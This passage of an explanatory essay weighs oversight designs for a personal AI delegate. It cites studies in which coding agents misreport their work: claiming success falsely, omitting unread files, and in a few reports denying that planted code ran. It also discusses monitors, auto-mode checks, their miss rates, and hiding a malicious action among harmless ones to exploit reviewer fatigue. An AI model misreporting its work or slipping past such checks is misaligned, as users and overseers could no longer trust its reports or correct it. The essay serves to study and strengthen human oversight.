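A report has to leave most things out, or it would be as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's more troubling finding is that an agent's report matched what it had done when it followed its plan, but the further it strayed, the more the report resembled the plan instead. If Ana's delegate planned to compare three restaurants but looked at only one, its report might still read like a comparison. The researchers measured only the sequence of steps, so this doesn't show that the reported outcomes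 were wrong.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

A separate analysis covered 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project. Another had just issued a fix and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check came from the previous version. Smaller groups of claims misreported a number or a test result, gave an unproven cause for a problem, or credited work to the wrong place. In many cases the agent had done real work, which made the false claim more believable.

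The 37% figure depends on a broad definition that includes errors as small as a miscounted to-do list. Baumann and colleagues cite another analysis of SWE-chat, by the research group Transluce, that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of sessions. The two analyses probably use very different thresholds for what counts. For a personal delegate, the right threshold depends on the claim. Miscounting archived receipts hardly matters, but wrongly telling Ana that her ticket is refundable until Thursday could cost her the ticket price.

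Agents also leave out things they should mention. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review a set of files left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers 62 trials in which an agent triggered planted code. The agents showed awareness of a risk in 46 trials but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports, and 3 of those falsely denied that the code had run.

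Inaccurate reports make summaries less valuable. If such reports hide a third of the errors the user in the example would otherwise spot, her monthly cost rises from €158 to about €175.

They also make repairs slower. When users in SWE-chat challenged a false claim, sorting it out took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times exclude users' reading and thinking.

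### Checking reports against the record

A second program can compare each claim with the log before the user sees the report. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of common reporting errors. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and compared it with the same model given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

| | Plain request | Checker with the list |
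|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 60% | 87% |
| Share of its alarms that were right | 79% | 91% |
| Overall score (macro-F1, out of 100) | 80.4 | 93.1 |

The overall score averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. The gain is large, but the same researchers wrote the list and labelled the claims, so the checker may reflect their view of what counts as support. A checker also needs testing against human judgement before anyone relies on it. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model judge whether the logs supported 99 claims, it accepted 67% of them, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%.

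#### Finding the decisions a user would want to know about

Every claim in a report can be true while the most important decision is missing. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acting as monitors can find such decisions in the code or the record. They used three sets of 100 examples:

- In SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a project's instructions. The monitor had to find the choices in the code that the instructions no longer covered.
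- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program that contradicted its instructions but still passed the existing tests. The monitor had to find the changes.
- In FeedbackTrace, they cut real SWE-chat sessions just before a user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision that the user was about to object to.

Eight models worked either from the raw material or from an "evidence-grounded behavior graph". A program that doesn't use a language model builds this graph by grouping related evidence and linking each piece to its source. For a session, the graph puts the user's request next to what the agent did and what the agent then told the user.

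The graph helped in most comparisons. On FeedbackTrace, all eight models cited the right evidence more often with the graph, but even the best did so in only 61% of sessions. Sun and colleagues examined three models' failures on FeedbackTrace and found that the monitor had access to the relevant evidence every time, so better records alone would not have prevented those failures.

A monitor must also stay quiet when there is nothing worth reporting. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models. From each set, they used 50 examples that warranted telling the user and 50 that didn't. With the graph, detection improved in all nine comparisons and false alarms fell in eight. The table shows the results for real sessions. Its last column applies the rates measured with the graph to the invented example, where 5 of 100 actions are wrong.

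| Monitor | Flagged when it should, raw → graph | Flagged when it shouldn't, raw → graph | Flags in a month of 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% | 4.7 errors, 80 false alarms |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% | 2.9 errors, 29 false alarms |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% | 2.7 errors, 15 false alarms |

Luna flags nearly everything, so it catches nearly all the errors, but Ana would soon stop reading its warnings. GLM-5.3 would give her about 18 items to check instead of 100, including about half the errors. With only 50 examples in each group, an eight-point improvement is only four examples, so the ranking of these models may not be reliable. The drop in GLM-5.3's false alarms, from 18 examples to 8, is more convincing.

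Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review procedure for the coding agent Codex and ran five research tasks with and without it. Without the review, the final reports left out or misdescribed important facts:

- One agent announced an improvement of 3.3 percentage points without disclosing that some of its training data came from the test it was using to measure the improvement.
- Another reported that a live connection worked, when its check had only read a stored response.
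- A third recommended one method over another after trying 167 settings for the first and one for the second, and didn't qualify its recommendation.
- A fourth disclosed that it had switched to a backup procedure but not that the backup changed how the experiment used random numbers.

In the fifth task, nobody had said which of two goals mattered more. The agent chose one and explained its assumption only in the final report. With the review, it asked first, and the user happened to make the same choice.

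With the review, the agent disclosed the problem in all five tasks. The researchers ran each task only once in each condition and chose tasks with known traps, so these cases show what reports can omit but not how often they omit it.

These checks depend on a complete record. A coding agent's commands go into a log automatically, but a personal delegate may phone a restaurant or use a website that keeps no history. Whoever sets one up should have it save confirmations, receipts and the options it rejected, so that Ana or a monitor can check its claims against them.

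### How often real users object

By September 2026, SWE-chat held almost 18,000 sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, users objected about ten times as often after a turn as during one. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Pushback includes correcting the agent, rejecting its work and reporting that something doesn't work, but Baumann and colleagues don't give separate figures for these.

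Developers pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code as in other sessions, so handing over the work didn't make them passive. But not every objection means the agent made a mistake, because "correction" also covers users who changed their minds. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. The developers had also chosen to publish their sessions, and those whose results they abandoned entirely may be missing.

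Anthropic's data on agent autonomy suggest that people move from approving each action to monitoring as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Part of that increase may be because users who no longer see approval prompts have to interrupt to reject an action.

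Both sets of figures come from people who are mostly at their desks. The median turn in SWE-chat lasts about 20 seconds, and a developer can often see straight away that a button doesn't work. Ana reads about the museum ticket days later and may be unable to see what went wrong. The high rate of objections shows that people will correct an agent when they notice a problem, but it is weak evidence of how many problems they would notice in a weekly summary.

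### Complaints and inspections

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in government. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, asked why the US Congress seemed to spend so little time inspecting federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's actions for violations on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups find out what agencies do, complain and seek a remedy.

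They argued that legislators had good reason to prefer complaints to inspections, so what looked like neglect could be a sensible choice. Inspectors spend most of their time on actions that harmed nobody, and because they can examine only a small sample, they miss many that did. Complaints direct attention to actions that somebody minds, and the people who complain do much of the monitoring.

A personal delegate can rely on complaints to reveal many of its errors. If it gives a colleague the wrong meeting time, the colleague will write to Ana. If it orders the wrong coat, Ana will object when she opens the parcel. But complaints reveal an error only if somebody sees the harm, has a reason to object, and knows whom to tell.

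Suppose instead that the delegate books Ana a hotel room for €96 when another site offers the same room for €84. Its summary lists a comfortable room within her price cap. Ana gets the room she expected, and the hotel and the booking site have no reason to complain about being paid more. The delegate could repeat this every month without anyone objecting. If its report called the room the cheapest available, Ana would have even less reason to check the price.

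Software has similar hidden harms. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code people kept and found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people had written the code themselves. A third of the weaknesses were of one type, so the gap may not reflect a general difference in safety. But a program with such a weakness can still run well, so a user who readily reports a broken button may never learn of it.

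Inspection can find these errors, though it is better at finding repeated errors than single ones. If Ana picks five of the month's 100 actions at random and checks them thoroughly, she has only a 5% chance of finding any particular error. But if the delegate overpays on one action in ten, she has a 41% chance of finding an example in the first month and a 79% chance within three months. She should choose the actions herself, because a delegate won't offer a mistake for inspection if it hasn't recognised it.

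The notice can also reveal some hidden errors. If it lists the other prices the delegate found, Ana can see the €84 room without searching again. But if the delegate never opened the cheaper site, the list will omit that room and still look complete. For the few hotel bookings she inspects, Ana should therefore run her own search soon after the notice arrives, before the prices change.

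## Combining the designs and checking that control is kept

Ana's delegate needs several of these designs at once, because none of them suits a calendar lookup, a train ticket and a rental deposit equally well. In the invented example that compares the designs individually, the delegate takes 100 actions a month and gets 5 of them wrong. Each error costs €40, and the user notices 60% of the errors in the actions she checks.

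| Setup | Monthly cost | Immediate questions | Errors left standing | What happens on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | €200 | 0 | 5 | The action proceeds |
| Immediate question every time | €180 | 100 | 2 | The action waits or lapses |
| Standing mandate for 80 actions, questions for 20 | €106 | 20 | 4.4, of which 4 cost only €15 | Covered actions proceed; the rest wait or lapse |
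| Draft every time | €130 | 0 | 2 | The draft waits or lapses |
| Review every five days | €134.50 | 0 | 2 | The question waits for the next review or lapses |
| Undo window of about 14 hours | €130 | 0 | 2.5 | The action stands |
| Weekly summaries | €158 | 0 | 2.5 | The action stands |

The total costs of drafts, reviews and undo windows are within €5 of each other, too close to rank given how much guesswork went into the cost of the user's attention. The mandate costs the least but leaves more than twice as many errors uncorrected as drafts do, because a price cap makes errors smaller without preventing them. A price cap can't make an awkward email less harmful, so if a delegate mostly writes to people, the number of errors is a better guide than the total cost.

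### A combined setup

Suppose the user keeps the mandate for 80 actions, but the delegate no longer asks immediately about all of the other 20. Instead, it takes 12 of them with an undo window, holds 6 as drafts and asks immediately about 2.

| Part | Calculation | Cost | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the mandate | | €10.00 | |
| 80 actions under the mandate | 4 × €15 | €60.00 | 4 |
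| 12 actions in an undo window | 12 × €0.20 + 0.3 × €4 + 0.3 × €40 | €15.60 | 0.3 |
| 6 drafts | 6 × €0.50 + 0.12 × €40 | €7.80 | 0.12 |
| 2 immediate questions | 2 × €1 + 0.04 × €40 | €3.60 | 0.04 |
| Total | | €97.00 | 4.46 |

The combination costs €97 for the month and cuts immediate questions from 100 to 2. The user still reads 12 notices and 6 drafts, but mostly when it suits her. The combination saves only €9 compared with the mandate and 20 questions, so its main benefit is 18 fewer interruptions.

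Most of the saving comes from the cap, as it does with the mandate alone. Without the cap, the total would be €197. The user should therefore leave an action out of the mandate if she can't limit what it might cost her.

The €97 doesn't include the cost of reporting on the 80 mandated actions, and weekly summaries would add €8. Repairing an error costs €20 in the example, more than the €15 that a capped error costs, so these summaries are worth reading only if they stop the delegate from repeating its mistakes. Preventing about one error every two months would cover their cost.

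A single purchase can also pass through several designs. If Ana's train ticket costs €60, the delegate buys it under the mandate, she can return it until Thursday, and it then appears in the weekly summary. If the ticket costs €75, the mandate doesn't cover it, so the delegate fills the cart and holds it as a draft. If the fare is about to rise and Ana hasn't opened the draft, the delegate asks her immediately. If she still doesn't answer, the purchase lapses.

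Some people already combine methods in this way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

### What changes the ranking

The next table shows how the totals change if the user catches fewer errors, or if one of the 100 actions is an irreversible payment that would lose €2,000 if it were wrong. Like any other action, that payment has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the two setups with a mandate, the cap excludes the payment, so the delegate asks the user about it.

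| Setup | 60% caught | 30% caught | 13.6% caught | 60% caught, one €2,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asking | €200 | €200 | €200 | €298 |
| Immediate question every time | €180 | €240 | €273 | €219 |
| Mandate for 80, questions for 20 | €106 | €118 | €125 | €145 |
| Draft every time | €130 | €190 | €223 | €169 |
| Review every five days | €135 | €195 | €227 | €174 |
| Undo window | €130 | €175 | €200 | €229 |
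| Weekly summaries | €158 | €183 | €197 | €257 |
| Combined setup | €97 | €107 | €113 | €136 |

A lower catch rate raises costs most in designs where the user has to read everything before the delegate acts. At a 30% catch rate, undo windows and weekly summaries both cost less than drafts. At 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, drafts and reviews cost more than never asking. The combined setup's cost changes little because most of its protection comes from the cap, which works whether or not the user is paying attention.

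Irreversible actions mainly raise the cost of the undo window. If a fifth of all actions are irreversible, using the window for everything costs €148 instead of €130. In the combined setup, the same share adds about €2, because only 12 actions rely on being reversed. Holding those 12 as drafts would also cost €15.60, not counting the delay.

Undo windows cost €60 more than drafts only because of the €2,000 payment. If a loosely written mandate allowed that payment, the combined setup would cost €196 instead of €136.

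Even at €136, the user faces an expected loss of €40 from approving a wrong payment when asked. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a remedy they call pre-commitment, in which the user records her own decision before seeing the agent's. Ana could type the landlord's account number from the lease before the delegate shows her the one it found, and the payment screen could block the payment if the two differ. She then can't approve the delegate's number without checking it.

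### A reviewer who tires

The table uses a fixed catch rate, but the rate probably depends on how much the user has to review. In Turan's simulation, for example, the reviewer tires after a set number of questions. That number, the reviewer's capacity, affects how many actions it is safest to send for review.

| Capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything goes to review |
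|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, sending more than the safest share of actions for review lets more dangerous actions through. This result comes from a model, not a human study. The 64% isn't a target for a personal delegate, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, compared with one in 20 in the invented example.

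The model does show why a short list may be worth more than the fixed catch rates suggest. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who answers 100 questions in a row catches about 56% of the errors on average, and asking about everything costs €189. The combined setup shows her only 20 items and costs about €83 if she catches every error she sees in time. Neither figure is a forecast, because the modelled reviewer never rests and starts out perfect, and Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

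An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26% for review never let it through until there were about 100 harmless actions. In Ana's case, an attacker might send a series of small, harmless invoices and then one with a changed account number.

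*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, 2026) likewise concludes that more human involvement isn't enough to make oversight effective. People need to see important decisions in time to change them.

### Routing each action automatically

Ana can't sort 100 actions a month by hand without losing the time that the delegate saves her. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, is a working example of automatic sorting. Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order, with some exceptions:

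1. The user's own rules come first. An action that matches an "allow", "ask" or "deny" rule needs no further check.
2. Reading files and editing them in the project folder go ahead.
3. The second model reviews everything else.
4. If it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason. It usually finds a safer way or asks the user.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. The user can resume auto mode by approving the action in question, but can't change either threshold. If there is no screen to ask the user on, current versions don't run the blocked action, but Claude continues with the rest of the task. The program also denies an action if the check returns no verdict.

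A personal delegate could use a similar order to choose among the designs:

1. If one of Ana's "never" rules covers the action, refuse it and report the refusal in the next summary.
2. If a mandate covers it and the amount is within the cap and the budget, act and list it in the summary.
3. If Ana can reverse it for at least as long as she usually takes to look, act and open an undo window.
4. If the delegate only needs an answer that can wait, save the question for the next review.
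5. Otherwise, hold the action as a draft, and ask immediately if the deadline will pass before she is likely to open it.

Ordinary code can check amounts and dates, but a model may have to judge whether an action is reversible or a message is routine. When the model is unsure, it should hold the action as a draft, because an unnecessary draft costs Ana only €0.50 of reading time, while treating her €900 deposit as routine carries an expected loss of €45. Holding the deposit as a draft reduces the expected loss to €18.50.

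In auto mode, if the user writes "don't push", the check blocks matching actions, but it may lose that instruction when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule when the user needs a guarantee. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. That may suit coding, but a personal delegate might then guess which train Ana prefers, and a check for dangerous actions would not catch that.

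The check doesn't receive the web pages or files that Claude has read, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly. But it may also lack the information that a fare has become non-refundable, unless whoever sets up the delegate passes it on.

The check's miss rate depends on what it is tested on. Besides the tests that gave miss rates of 11% and 17%, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into coding sessions. Improvements to the check reduced its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

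A change of default that Anthropic announced in October 2026 is extending auto mode beyond coding to most Claude apps. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it published with the announcement cover only Claude Code. They don't show how well the check recognises an email the user wouldn't want to send.

### Whether the check replaces the user's judgement

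One can object that this kind of routing removes the user's control while appearing to protect it. A model selects which actions she sees, using a standard of risk that a company chose, and she never considers the ones it lets through. Making fewer decisions also gives her less practice at making them, which is the decline that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. If she approved each one, she would lose the benefit of delegating, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she could miss a breach of confidentiality. They argue that she still exercises oversight if she sets rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspects the results and revises the rules. They see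 this as adding to her interventions during the work, not replacing them, because her rules also determine when the agent must come back to her.

Baum and colleagues draw on the idea that a system "tracks" a person's reasons if different reasons would have led it to behave differently. Ana can test her delegate this way. If she decides that her health is nobody's business at work, the delegate should stop mentioning her dentist when it moves a meeting. If it doesn't, the rules aren't conveying her judgement, however many there are.

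The reply works for someone who wrote or at least examined the rules, but much less well for someone who received them in a software update. Auto mode applies the user's own rules first, and she can switch it off, but the rest of the standard comes from Anthropic. A default she never noticed doesn't meet Turan's stricter condition, which allows a person to hand over particular kinds of decision if she consents, can see how reliable the check is and can take the decisions back.

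Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the rules must answer for the results even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. If Ana's delegate double-books a colleague while following sensible rules, Ana still owes the colleague an explanation. Baum and colleagues recognise the danger of an illusion of control. Yan's rule-writers, for example, felt in control while approving most of the overreach they were asked about.

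### What other platforms do

OpenAI also combined three kinds of control in its browsing agent, Operator. The agent asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Requiring the user to watch gives strong protection but takes up the time the user hoped to save.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation, or return control so that a person can change the details or add information. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose which actions need a person's decision, and the person can then approve, edit or reject each one. Both returning control and allowing edits are close to offering a draft for approval, because the user can correct a mistake without abandoning the task.

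Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions that are uncertain or could have a large effect. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that a user can undo each group at once, which would help Ana cancel a hotel and the dinner near it together. Under Singapore's guidance on agents, organisations should require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and wherever the user has set a limit.

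These controls cover questions, drafts, limits and reversal, but none provides a regular time for the agent to ask saved-up questions. Several companies also favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible only if the evidence of reliability goes beyond a record of approvals, since users may have approved actions out of fatigue.

### A monthly test of control

Testing the user, the rules and the delegate together gives better proof. Ana could do this once a month, perhaps at one of her reviews. The thresholds below are rules of thumb based on the invented example, not findings from experiments.

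| Reading | Result that should trigger a change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Fewer than 6 of the last 12 | Reduce the number of drafts and notices, and have her supply key details of large payments herself |
| Summaries and notices opened | Fewer than three of the month's four summaries, or fewer than half the undo notices in time | Shorten the summaries, or hold the actions behind the unread notices as drafts |
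| Corrections made | None in six months, or the same one twice | Inspect five actions chosen at random, or turn the repeated correction into a rule |
| Time spent | Reading time halves while approvals stay the same, or a €900 payment gets no more time than a €9 one | Limit the number of items per sitting and take a break |
| Rules widened | Any wider rule that she doesn't remember agreeing to | Restore the narrower rule |
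| What the delegate may do | She thinks a limit is tighter than it is | Tighten the limit to what she said |

#### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. They cite research on airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags and records whether the screener reports them. To test Ana in the same way, a separate program could change the date in a hotel draft. Whatever she answers, the program must withdraw the false draft before it takes effect, then tell her about it.

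In the combined setup, the user sees 20 items a month, and on average one contains a real error. Adding two items with planted errors each month would be enough to test whether she notices mistakes, and would bring the average to three errors in 22 items. Adding ten would give an answer sooner, but more than a third of the items she read would then contain errors, which would make her unusually alert.

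With so few, she has to judge the result over six months. Someone who catches 60% of errors on average would still score below 6 out of 12 about 16% of the time, compared with about 88% for someone who catches 30%. A low six-month score is therefore a good reason to reduce the load, but a single missed error isn't.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of surveillance, and that people may start working just to score well on them. If every planted error is a wrong date, Ana will learn to check only dates, so the errors should vary. Only Ana should see the results, because a delegate that can predict what she won't inspect could hide mistakes there.

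#### Reading the other results

She can't reverse an action if she doesn't open the notice. If she opens half of the notices in time, an action with an undo window costs €1.66 on average, compared with €1.30 for a draft. Drafts are then better as long as the delay costs less than €0.36.

A month without corrections means little, because in the combined setup she would catch only about one real error every two months. Even if she read everything with her usual care, 58% of months would pass without a correction, though six in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. The planted errors help explain why she has made no corrections. If she catches most of them, the delegate has probably improved and she can consider widening a mandate, but if she misses most of them, she has probably stopped reading.

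Rules tend to widen without anyone reviewing them as a whole. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules effectively allowed any command. Auto mode suspends the broadest ones while it is running, but they apply again when the user leaves it. Ana's monthly list should show the old and new versions of each changed rule side by side.

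For the last reading, Ana writes down from memory the most her delegate can spend without asking, whom it can write to, and what it does if she doesn't answer. She then compares her answers with the actual rules. If she writes €50 and the cap is €70, the cap should become €50 until she deliberately raises it.

Ana can also test the limits by telling the delegate to buy a €90 ticket without asking her. If the program that enforces the €70 cap lets the order through, she should suspend the mandate until someone has fixed the program. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deleted file. If the delegate returns a summary anyway, Ana should stop relying on its reports until she has checked them against the receipts.
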